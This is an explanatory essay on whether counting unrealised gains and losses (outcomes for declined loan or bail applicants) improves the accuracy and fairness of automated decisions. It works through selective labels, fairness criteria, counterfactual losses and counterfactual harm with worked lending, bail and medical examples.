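# Learning from unrealised gains and losses: can it make automated decisions both more accurate and fairer?

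## Realised and unrealised outcomes in automated decisions

An automated decision system uses a prediction about a person to make a choice about them, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a job interview or release a defendant before trial. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes such systems as already common in lending, hiring and online advertising, and spreading into child-welfare screening, public health and welfare eligibility. Developers usually build the predictive part from records of past cases. Each record pairs what an organisation knew about a person with what happened afterwards, and a learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that link the two.

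For many decisions, these records are systematically incomplete. A lender discovers whether someone repays only by lending to them. If it declines the application, it never finds out whether it turned away a good customer or avoided a default. The *realised outcome* is what happened after the lender's decision, and the *unrealised outcome* is what would have happened under the other decision. Most systems learn only from realised outcomes, but some researchers now argue that taking unrealised outcomes into account would make decisions better for the lender and fairer between groups of applicants.

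### A lender's gains and losses

Suppose a lender earns g on each loan that the borrower repays and loses l on each default. Let D = 1 if the lender grants the loan and D = 0 if it declines, and let Y₁ = 1 if the applicant would repay a loan if given one and Y₁ = 0 if the applicant would default. Y₁ is a *potential outcome*, meaning the result a case would have under a particular decision, whether or not anyone takes that decision. The decision and the potential outcome can combine in four ways.

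| | Would repay (Y₁ = 1) | Would default (Y₁ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted (D = 1) | Realised gain: the lender earns g and sees it | Realised loss: the lender loses l and sees it |
| Loan declined (D = 0) | Unrealised gain: the lender misses g and never knows | Unrealised loss: the lender avoids l and never knows |

The lender's accounts show zero for everyone in the bottom row, although declining was a mistake in one cell and the right decision in the other. How much the mistake matters depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. With g = 100 and l = 400, one default cancels the earnings from four repaid loans, so the lender makes money on a group of similar applicants only if more than 80% of them repay. In general, the break-even share is l/(g + l).

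When a lender grants a loan, the unrealised outcome is known, because the lender would have earned nothing by declining. But this holds only for the lender's own earnings. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, point out that a student whom one college rejects may still graduate from another. Similarly, a declined borrower may find credit elsewhere, on better or worse terms.

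Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that lenders should count the unrealised gains and losses from applicants they decline. They say that ignoring these applicants, or assuming that all of them would have defaulted, creates a feedback loop in which the lender gathers little data on people it has historically excluded, remains unsure about them, and so keeps excluding them. They conclude that optimising over unrealised gains and losses "can improve performance as well as fairness". For supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes, they treat this as an established finding and cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own decisions, they say only that their own lending simulation suggests it can hold. Whether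 the claim is true depends on the definitions of "counterfactual", "performance", "fairness" and "reinforcement learning", each of which has several meanings in this literature.

### Selective labels

A *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term *selective labels* for data in which earlier human decisions determine which cases have a label. Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges do not release people at random, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further step, in which the judge sets an amount and the defendant either pays it or does not. A defendant who cannot raise the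 money is therefore also missing from the outcome data, even if the judge was willing to release them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which the recorded label is Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 for selected cases and 0 for the rest. A lender's data would therefore show a repaid loan as 1, and both a default and a declined application as 0. An analyst who overlooks Z will make the common error of treating every declined applicant as a defaulter, an assumption Lee and colleagues warn against.

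Dropping the declined cases avoids that error but leaves a subtler one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model built on the remaining cases doesn't estimate what its users want to know. A lender wants to know whether this applicant will repay, but the model estimates whether an applicant will repay *given that a loan officer already expected them to*. The two can differ greatly if loan officers noticed things that were never recorded in the database, such as how an applicant explained a gap in employment.

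*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes exactly how past decisions distort the data. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each kind of case. The data that a policy generates follow the true distribution of applicants multiplied by the policy's probability of accepting each kind of applicant. The data therefore contain few examples of applicants the policy is unlikely to accept, and none of those it never accepts, however many apply. The paper gives the example of a racist initial policy that rejects everyone from one group. The lender then has no data on that group, and a model fitted to everybody else is not guaranteed to be right about them.

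Missing outcomes also hide one kind of mistake more than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its human loan officers. Where the algorithm was stricter than the officers, the loan had been made and the repayment record showed which decision was right. Where the algorithm was more lenient, there was no loan and so no record, yet those were the cases that mattered for the company's hope of widening access to credit. D'Amour adds that the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and can see the loss in its accounts, but refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant and leaves no record of the mistake. A lender that improves its system by studying its visible mistakes will therefore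 tend to become stricter.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A woman applies for a loan, and the lender declines. One counterfactual question is whether she would have repaid the loan if the lender had granted it. Another is whether the lender would have granted the loan if she had been a man. Nilforoshan and colleagues sort causal definitions of fairness into two families, based on whether they involve the effect of the decision on a person's outcome or the effect of the person's group on the decision.

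These questions require different methods. By making some loans it would normally refuse, the lender can learn how often people like this woman repay, though not what she herself would have done last year. Such loans cannot answer the question about gender, which requires a causal model of what else would have been different if she had been a man. For example, if employers pay women less for the same work, her male counterpart would have had a higher salary on the application form.

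*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would be the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the condition as E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X], where X is the applicant's recorded features and D(a′) is the decision after a hypothetical change of group to a′. This means that, among applicants with identical records, the share the lender accepts must equal the share it would accept if their group were different.

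The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates a looser version of the idea with a loan decision that stays the same if the applicant's race or gender differs while all other attributes are held constant. If this test is taken literally, any rule that ignores gender passes it. The causal version is stricter because it also covers indirect effects. A rule that uses only salary passes the looser test but can fail the causal one, since changing the applicant's gender may change the salary.

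Some statisticians doubt that the question about groups has a definite answer. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a researcher must specify what changing someone's race would consist of before asking what race causes. Researchers can get around this by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. This experiment can actually be run, but it measures the effect of a name on a recruiter, not the effect of having lived as a member of another group.

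Three terms with similar names address two different questions. *Counterfactual utility*, a score that counts both the realised outcome and the outcome of the decision not taken, concerns the question about decisions. So does *counterfactual equalized odds*, which compares acceptance rates among people who would have had the same outcome if accepted. *Counterfactual fairness* concerns the question about groups, and compares a person with the same person in another group. The paper by Zhou and colleagues that Lee and colleagues cite for supervised learning makes this second kind of comparison. Evidence that such comparisons help does not by itself show that a lender gains by counting the loans it refused.

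### What "better performance" can mean

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and someone knows which of them would repay, although no real lender could know this. The lender still earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default.

| | Majority | Minority | Minority minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay / would default | 80 / 20 | 75 / 25 | |
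| Repayers accepted | 72 | 45 | |
| Defaulters accepted | 8 | 5 | |
| Granted loans repaid | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Selection rate | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Repayers accepted, as a share of all repayers | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Classification accuracy | 84% | 65% | −19 points |
| Lender's profit | 4,000 | 2,500 | |

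*Classification accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the potential outcome, that is, loans for repayers and refusals for defaulters. Over both groups, the lender gets 149 of 200 decisions right, or 74.5%, and earns 6,500. If it accepted everybody, accuracy would rise to 77.5%, because 155 of the 200 would repay, and every gap between the groups in selection and error rates would close. The new policy could truthfully be called more accurate and fairer, but the lender would lose 2,500 and defaults would rise from 13 to 45. This happens because accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, while in this example a default costs the lender four times as much as a missed customer.

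*Prediction error*, by contrast, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happens, often as the average squared distance. Suppose a model lowers its estimate of the probability that a future defaulter will repay from 60% to 30%. The error shrinks, but both estimates are below the 80% break-even point, so the lender declines either way. Kilbertus and colleagues observe more generally that utility does not depend on a model's exact values above or below the cut-off. Lower prediction error in a supervised experiment therefore does not by itself show any gain from decisions.

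*Profit* in the ordinary sense counts a declined application as zero. Kilbertus and colleagues use this convention, with a gain of 1 − c for a repaid loan, a loss of c for a default and zero for a refusal, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the lender's costs. They considered adding a term for declined applicants that would depend on whether each one would have repaid, but dropped it because selective labels make it impossible to compute. Counterfactual utility includes such a term. Niki Kilbertus is an author of both this paper and the one on counterfactual utility, but the two papers define "utility" differently.

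The table has no row for *applicants' welfare*, and the other measures are poor substitutes for it. Mitchell and colleagues note that a loan to someone unable to repay can damage that person's credit score, so acceptance is not always a benefit. They also object to treating all wrong refusals as equally harmful, because being refused a loan for education will usually change a person's life more than being refused one of similar size for a holiday home.

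The table also shows that an unrealised gain is worth something to the lender only to the extent that it can learn to recognise the applicants who would have repaid. The lender refused 30 such minority applicants and so missed gains of 3,000. It also refused 20 who would have defaulted, and so avoided losses of 8,000. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, accepting all 50 would leave it 5,000 worse off.

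### What "fairer" can mean

The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between groups in the share of applicants accepted, here −30 points. When it is zero, the policy satisfies *demographic parity*. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity as a goal. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a lender that made no mistakes would fail to satisfy it. In the table, such a lender would accept 80 majority and 75 minority applicants, a gap of 5 points.

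The *false-positive rate* is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of would-be repayers who do not. Each rate has its own gap between the groups. A negative selection-rate gap and a positive false-negative gap both mean that the minority fares worse. The false-positive gap of −20 points is harder to interpret. It means that minority defaulters get loans less often, and whether this harms them depends on whether an unaffordable loan is a benefit. Other authors, such as D'Amour, label the outcomes the opposite way round, with default as the "positive" result, so that a wrongly refused applicant is a false positive.

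*Equality of opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, applies only to people who would succeed. It requires Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1) to be the same in each group, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one. In the table, these rates are 90% and 60%, and the gap between them is the false-negative gap with its sign reversed. If the false-positive rates also match, the policy satisfies *equalized odds*. A lender that predicts perfectly meets both criteria. Hardt and colleagues count this among the criteria's main advantages, because a lender can become fairer by predicting better.

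Their paper assumes that the outcome is available for everyone in the data. Selective labels break that assumption and can make decisions look fairer than they are. Suppose the lender in the table audits itself with its own repayment records. Those records include only people it accepted, so the acceptance rate among known repayers is 100% in both groups, with no measured gap. Among the borrowers in the records, 90% repaid in each group. The lender can therefore see the unequal selection rates in the table, but none of the disparities in error rates.

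A single policy also cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that, when groups differ in their true success rates and prediction is imperfect, a score cannot both have equal error rates across groups and mean the same thing in each group. This conflict was central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the score had misclassified black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that among defendants rated higher-risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested.

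The table omits counterfactual fairness because it concerns what would have happened to particular individuals, which counts alone cannot establish. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) disputes a claim that it is equivalent to demographic parity, which requires only equal selection rates across groups in a population. Silva argues that for any rule with equal selection rates, an adversary can find a causal model that fits all the data but under which the rule is not counterfactually fair. Any claim to have achieved counterfactual fairness therefore depends on a causal model as well as on data.

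Low gaps are also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a lottery that accepts each applicant with the same probability satisfies counterfactual fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. They also prove that maximising utility under any of several causal fairness constraints almost always gives a policy that is worse than some unconstrained policy for everyone whose preferences fall in a broad and natural class. In their example of college admissions, the constrained policy yields fewer graduates and a less diverse student body. A fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the policy affected the people it was supposed to help.

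### Three settings for learning

In *supervised learning*, the system receives past cases with their outcomes and learns to predict the outcome from the features. Its own choices do not affect the data. A researcher can hide some outcomes to imitate declined loans, then check the system's predictions against them. A working lender can never do this, because it does not observe whether declined applicants would have repaid. Having the hidden outcomes makes supervised experiments easy to evaluate, but it also removes the difficulty that makes unrealised outcomes interesting.

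A *bandit* problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Researchers call this *partial feedback*. In the lending version, the system uses an applicant's features to decide whether to lend, and it observes the repayment outcome only if it lends. Because its decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from, the system may have reason to accept some uncertain applicants just to learn whether they repay, which is called *exploration*. Its decisions do not, however, affect who applies later.

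Full *reinforcement learning* drops that last restriction, so a decision can change the situations the system faces later. A borrower who defaults has a worse credit record the next time they apply, and people in a neighbourhood where every application has been refused may stop applying. Mitchell and colleagues give the example that refusing a loan to one family member can affect another's ability to repay. They also cite work by Harcourt showing that decisions based on prediction can reduce social welfare when people change their behaviour in response. A lending policy in this setting therefore has to be judged on how it changes the population as well as on the loans it makes.

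Lee and colleagues say they use "reinforcement learning" in a broad sense that includes bandits. Their simulation generates all the applicants in advance and divides them into successive quarters, so a loan in one quarter can change what the lender knows in the next but cannot change who applies. Their evidence about reinforcement learning therefore covers partial feedback, but not what happens when lending changes the borrowers themselves.

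## Theory: does counting unrealised gains and losses change the best decision?

A lender that wants to count the outcomes it never sees has to estimate how often the applicants it declined would have repaid, and decide how much a forgone repayment or an avoided default should count. To isolate the second problem, suppose the lender already knows p, the probability that a given applicant would repay. (Estimating p is hard when outcomes are missing.) If counting unrealised outcomes still changes the lender's best decision, the change must come from how much those outcomes count.

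### Three scores for the same loan

Let d be the lender's decision and y the applicant's potential outcome, coded 1 and 0 as before. With a gain of g or a loss of l on each loan, the lender's *realised profit* is

d(yg − (1 − y)l).

Granting the loan brings in pg − (1 − p)l on average, and declining brings in nothing. The lender should therefore grant when pg > (1 − p)l, which rearranges to p > l/(g + l), the break-even share from the earlier example.

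Now let the lender also credit itself with l for every default it avoided and charge itself g for every good loan it missed. A declined applicant then scores (1 − y)l − yg, which is exactly the negative of what the loan would have earned. Call the total the *two-sided profit*:

(2d − 1)(yg − (1 − y)l) = 2d(yg − (1 − y)l) − (yg − (1 − y)l).

The right-hand side is twice the lender's realised profit minus a term that does not contain d, so the lender's decisions cannot affect that term. Maximising two-sided profit therefore gives the same rule and cut-off as maximising realised profit, whatever the values of g and l.

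Missed customers are a reason to lend more and avoided defaults are a reason to lend less, but realised profit already accounts for both. A lender that counted missed customers as losses but did not count avoided defaults as gains would lower its cut-off to l/(2g + l) and make some loans that lose money on average.

Lee and colleagues print a different formula. They describe declining a repayer as an opportunity cost and declining a defaulter as sound judgment, which fits two-sided profit. But their utility for a declined applicant is (1 − y)g − yl. It credits g, rather than l, for declining a defaulter, and charges l, rather than g, for declining a repayer. With the amounts swapped, every correct decision scores g and every mistake scores −l, so the utility simplifies to

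(g + l)·1[d = y] − l,

where 1[d = y] is 1 if the decision matches the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. For constant g and l this is just classification accuracy on a different scale, so call it the *accuracy score*. A lender maximises it by granting whenever repayment is likelier than default. The cut-off is 1/2, however large the loss is compared with the gain.

Take a loan that earns 0.4 if the borrower repays and loses 1 otherwise, and an applicant with p = 0.6.

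| Score | Cut-off for p | Average score if granted | Average score if declined | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised profit | 0.714 | −0.16 | 0 | Decline |
| Two-sided profit | 0.714 | −0.16 | +0.16 | Decline |
| Accuracy score | 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.44 | Grant |

Granting scores −0.16 in every row. It still ranks above declining under the accuracy score, which counts declining as a loss of 0.44 even though a lender that declines this applicant loses no money.

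In the earlier example of 200 applicants, accepting everybody raised accuracy and closed the gaps between the groups, but lost the lender money. A lender that maximised the accuracy score would choose a similar trade-off. If it couldn't tell apart the 50 minority applicants it had refused, it would accept them all, because 60% of them would repay. Minority repayers would then get loans 10 percentage points more often than majority repayers, instead of 30 points less often. This would raise the accuracy score by 5,000 and reduce the lender's profit by 5,000.

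A public lender, for example, might still want a cut-off of 1/2 because it thinks refusing a creditworthy person does harm well beyond the lost g. If it counts a loss of c for each declined repayer and a gain of e for each declined defaulter, the general cut-off is (l + e)/(g + l + c + e), and it can choose c to get the cut-off it wants. But choosing c this way means deciding whose losses matter, which requires no information about declined applicants.

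### When the number of loans is fixed

The three scores no longer lead to different decisions if the lender must make exactly n loans and every loan has the same g and l. Expected realised profit is then (g + l) times the sum of p over the borrowers, minus nl. Since nl is fixed, the lender does best by picking the n applicants with the highest p. Two-sided profit is twice the realised profit minus a constant, and the accuracy score is the sum of (g + l)(2p − 1) over the borrowers plus a constant, so picking the same n applicants maximises all three scores.

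Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, state a more general result that covers any scarce resource, such as specialist appointments or places in a programme for gifted children. At a fixed capacity, every loss that assigns zero cost to correct decisions selects the same allocation, the one that reaches the most people with y = 1. A short calculation shows why. Suppose giving the resource to someone with y = 0 costs a, and withholding it from someone with y = 1 costs b. Let k be the capacity as a share of the population, π the share with y = 1, and T the share who have y = 1 and receive the resource. The expected loss is

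a(k − T) + b(π − T).

The decision-maker cannot change k or π, so the only way to reduce the loss is to increase T. All three lending scores fit this form once we drop the terms that depend only on y. The pair (a, b) is (l, g) for realised profit, (2l, 2g) for two-sided profit and (g + l, g + l) for the accuracy score.

Realised profit and the accuracy score are guaranteed to lead to the same decision only if the lender must use its whole budget and the loans have the same g and l. Suppose g = 0.4 and l = 1, and the lender can make up to three loans to applicants with p = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Realised profit is highest with two loans, but the accuracy score is highest with three. Now suppose the lender must make one loan, either to an applicant with p = 0.9, g = 0.1 and l = 1 or to one with p = 0.75, g = 0.4 and l = 0.6. The loan to the first, safer applicant loses 0.01 on average, while the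 other earns 0.15. The accuracy score is still higher for the safer applicant, at 0.88 compared with 0.5, because it does not account for how little a repaid loan to that person earns.

In Lee and colleagues' lending simulation, the lender sets its cut-off each quarter based on the available budget, so the choice of score may matter less than the formulas suggest. However, the training objective uses yet another method to score applicants who were declined.

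With a fixed budget, changing the score also doesn't help a group the lender knows little about. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80% of whom would repay, but the lender has detailed records on only one group. It can separate that group into 50 people with p = 0.95 and 50 with p = 0.65, while everyone in the other group gets p = 0.8. If the lender can make 50 loans, all of them go to the well-documented group under any of the three scores. Bachmat and Livni Navon call this an information gap. In their simulation with room for 1% of the population, the group with more spread-out predictions received a large majority of the places.

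A fairness constraint can change the allocation, but it can also reduce the expected number of repaid loans. Equality of opportunity would require the lender in this example to make about 23 loans to the well-documented group and 27 to the other, and the expected number repaid would drop from 47.5 to about 43.4. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss can be much larger. In extreme cases, equality of opportunity sends nearly all of the resource to a group about which the decision-maker knows almost nothing, and they find no upper bound on the loss. Better records on the poorly documented group would also change who gets a loan, but by improving the estimates of p.

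### What additive scores can and cannot change

Realised profit and two-sided profit give the same rule because of a more general result, which Koch and Imai (2026) derive in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. A *counterfactual loss* is a score, with lower values better, that may depend on a person's outcomes under every possible decision, whereas an ordinary loss depends only on the outcome of the decision taken. Koch and Imai ask when data can show which of two policies has the lower expected counterfactual loss.

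Even a randomised trial can fail to show whether a treatment kills patients who would have lived without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. A randomised trial of either treatment would show the same survival rates, 80% with treatment and 50% without. But half of the patients killed by the risky treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while the gentle treatment kills nobody. To see this difference, a researcher would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

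Koch and Imai assume *strong ignorability*, which means that among people with the same recorded features, past decisions are unrelated to the potential outcomes and every possible decision had some chance of being made. A randomised trial meets both conditions, but loan records may violate both, since loan officers act on things they never write down and may always reject some kinds of applicant.

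Under strong ignorability, Koch and Imai prove that data can identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is *additive*, meaning that it has the form

ℓ(d; y, x) = w(y, x) + Σₖ ωₖ(d, yₖ, x).

Here x is the person's features, y is the full list of their potential outcomes and yₖ is the outcome under decision k. Each ωₖ scores one potential outcome, given the decision taken. The term w may combine outcomes in any way, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when the analyst compares policies. "Identify" means that any two populations that would generate the same data give the same answer.

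Additivity is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the analyst needs only the rate of each outcome among people who received the corresponding decision. Without additivity, the comparison between decisions depends on how often a combination of outcomes occurs, such as "died after treatment but would have lived without it". The gentle and risky treatments then have different expected losses even though they produce identical trial data.

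When there are only two options, any decision that is best under an additive loss is also best under some ordinary loss. Suppose a lender subtracts g from its score when it declines a repayer. It can instead subtract nothing and add an extra g when it lends to a repayer. This raises the score for every repayer by g whether the lender lends or declines, so the difference between the two decisions stays the same. Making the same kind of change for defaulters turns two-sided profit into twice the realised profit.

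But the equivalent ordinary loss can differ from the lender's original one. The accuracy score, which is also additive, is equivalent to the ordinary loss of an imaginary lender that earns g + l on each repaid loan and loses g + l on each default. Counting unrealised outcomes in that way has the same effect as changing how much the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default, which is why the cut-off moved.

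With three or more options, this rearrangement can fail. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. They add a regret term, an extra loss for choosing a harsh option when a more lenient one would have led to no crime. Suppose the loss is 100 for a new crime, 10 for supervision and 15 for detention, with an added regret of 20 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released.

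| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no crime if released | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of no crime if supervised | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of no crime if detained | 100% | 100% |
| Expected loss from release | 30 | 80 |
| Expected loss from supervision | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss from detention, without regret | 15 | 15 |
| Expected loss from detention, with regret | 29 | 19 |

The judge detains both defendants without the regret term, but supervises A and detains B with it. No ordinary loss that uses the same weights for both defendants can reproduce this. Such a loss compares supervision with detention using only the outcomes of those two options, which are the same for A and B. The regret term also depends on what would have happened under release. Koch and Imai describe this as adding the *difficulty* of a decision to its accuracy, because a good result counts for more when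 few of the alternatives would also have produced one.

Adding a third option is not enough by itself to change the best decision. Suppose a lender chooses among several loan sizes and scores each choice by its profit minus the profits it would have made on all the other sizes. The score is again twice the profit on the chosen size, minus a total that no decision affects, so the best size is unchanged. The recommendation can change only if the amount subtracted for a missed outcome depends on which decision the person got instead. In the example, detaining someone who would have been fine if released carries a regret, but supervising that same person does not.

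### Scores that depend on pairs of outcomes

A lender that counts only its own money never needs more than an additive score, because declining always earns it zero. The problem is harder when the outcome can vary under either decision, as when a patient may live or die with or without a treatment. With two decisions and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four types of person, which statisticians call *principal strata*. Some patients survive either way, some die either way, some survive only with the treatment and some survive only without it.

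Richens and colleagues use these comparisons to define harm. The *counterfactual harm* of an action is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under some default action, counting only the cases where they would have been better off. Its benefit is the expected amount by which the action leaves them better off than the default would have, counting only the cases where it does. They prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals its benefit minus its harm. In their example, with no treatment as the default, the gentle treatment has a benefit of 30 percentage points of survival and no harm, while the risky one has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10, so a doctor who only maximises survival is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to causing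 harm. Any positive λ favours the gentle treatment.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice, who expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. It treats market swings that would have happened anyway as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return, and it makes the trade if its harm aversion is high enough.

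Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They took no drug as the default and the reduction in symptoms as the utility. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the 19.3 mg dose, small gains in average effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while giving up only 2% of the effect. These results depend on the model as well as on the trials. The calculation assumes that whatever is particular to a patient stays the same when the dose changes. Richens and colleagues say that their method needs a known causal model, and that without one an analyst can only put an upper bound on the harm.

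The measure also depends heavily on the default action. If a bank's default is to refuse a loan, refusing someone causes zero harm by definition, because refusal is compared with itself, and the bank can harm people only by lending to them. If the default is to lend, refusing a person who would have benefited from the loan counts as harm. A bank trying to avoid harm would therefore lean towards refusing under the first default and towards lending under the second, and the mathematics doesn't determine which default is right.

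Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build a similar concern into the score. As Koch and Imai describe it, their loss treats killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save a patient who would have died, a version of the principle "do no harm". If the loss weighted the two mistakes equally, it would be additive, and with only two options it would reduce to an ordinary loss. The asymmetry makes the score attractive, but it also prevents data from identifying the score.

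Principal strata can also be used to define fairness. In 2023, Imai and Jiang proposed *principal fairness*, which requires that people whom the decision would affect in the same way have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. For a lender concerned only with its own accounts, this is the same as equalized odds, because the only types are repayers and defaulters. The two criteria differ in college admissions, where a rejected student may graduate from another college.

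Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants who would graduate if admitted. In each group, 50 would graduate even if this college rejected them, and the other 50 need the place to graduate. The college admits 40 applicants who need the place and 10 who do not from the first group, and 10 who need it and 40 who do not from the second. Equality of opportunity holds, since the college admits half of the capable applicants in each group. Principal fairness fails, since applicants who need the place have an 80% chance of getting it in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. The college could not detect this failure from its admissions records, or even from perfect records of who graduated where, because those records show only what happened after the decision it made, not what would have happened after the opposite one.

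### The dispute over pairs nobody observes

Some statisticians reject scores of this kind. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) collect the objections and respond to them in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. One objection is that such scores are irrational. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine someone who must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of killing them and the other with a 1/7 chance. They give this person an asymmetric utility: 1 for choosing the 1/6 gun when only the other would have killed them, and 1/2 for choosing the 1/7 gun when only the other would have killed them. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the 1/6 gun and 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 for the 1/7 gun, so maximising it means choosing the deadlier gun.

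Koch and colleagues reply that the utility is absurd for guns but might be reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to bail, where about 83% of defendants avoid rearrest if the judge releases them and about 86% do if the judge sets cash bail, which may lead to detention. A judge might still prefer release, believing that causing a rearrest through state coercion is worse than failing to prevent one. That seems a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, because a utility function describes what someone cares about, and an ordinary utility with badly chosen weights can also lead to choosing the deadlier gun.

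Sawant and Stensrud raise the related objection that these scores can produce circular preferences. Koch and colleagues give a simple case. Treatment A leads to a health score of 2, 4 or 9, treatment B to 1, 6 or 8, and treatment C to 3, 5 or 7. Each treatment's three scores are equally likely, and the treatments' scores are independent of one another. Suppose a doctor prefers whichever treatment is more likely to give the better result. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

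The reply is that the circle appears only if the doctor ranks treatments by their realised outcomes. Koch and colleagues instead define preferences over the decision together with all of its potential outcomes. "A when the alternative was B" is then a different option from "A when the alternative was C", and the circle disappears. They prove that such preferences can be consistent, in the sense that they satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The doctor still has to pick one treatment, though. Scoring all three together avoids a circle, but the ranking of A against B may then depend on what C is like.

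Others object to the pairs themselves. According to Koch and colleagues, Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", and Sarvet and Stensrud complain that there is no direct evidence that principal strata exist. Koch and colleagues reply that it isn't a statistician's job to tell decision-makers what to value. On that view, a judge may care about causing a rearrest, but the judge still can't find out how often that happens.

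In the bail example, the better decision under the asymmetric utility depends on h, the share of defendants who would avoid rearrest only if the judge released them without bail. Because 6/7 avoid rearrest with cash bail and 5/6 without it, the share who would avoid rearrest only with cash bail must be h + 1/42. Release scores h and cash bail scores half of h + 1/42, so release is better whenever h is above 1/42, or about 2.4%. The two rearrest rates are compatible with any h from 0 to 1/7, or about 14%. Assuming independence gives h = 5/42, or about 12%, which favours release, but no data on these defendants' rearrests could confirm that assumption.

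A common response is *partial identification*, which finds the range of possible values and then chooses a policy that is robust across that range. Koch and colleagues warn that this approach can be conservative and may fail to give a recommendation. The choice can also depend on how "robust" is defined. If the judge compares the lowest possible score of each option, cash bail is better, with 1/84 against 0 for release. If the judge instead minimises the largest possible loss from a wrong choice, release is better, because wrongly choosing release would lose at most 1/84, while wrongly choosing cash bail could lose 5/84.

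Koch and Imai avoid this problem for yes-or-no outcomes by assuming that moving from one decision to the next never makes anyone's outcome worse. Every counterfactual loss then becomes additive, and data that satisfy strong ignorability can identify the best policy. The judge would have to assume that cash bail never causes a rearrest. Cash bail would then be the better choice, but only because this assumption sets h to zero and so excludes the harm that the asymmetric utility was meant to count.

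## Theory: what can be known about people who were declined

The lender in the last section already knew p, the probability that a given applicant would repay. A real lender has to estimate p from the loans it has made. It can learn about declined applicants from those loans only if the declined applicants resemble the accepted ones in the relevant ways.

### Reweighting accepted applicants

Koch and Imai assume strong ignorability, which would guarantee this resemblance. Its first part, *selection on observables*, is that accepted and declined applicants with identical records would repay at the same rate. Its second part, *overlap*, is that every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan, so the lender has borrowers of each kind to learn from.

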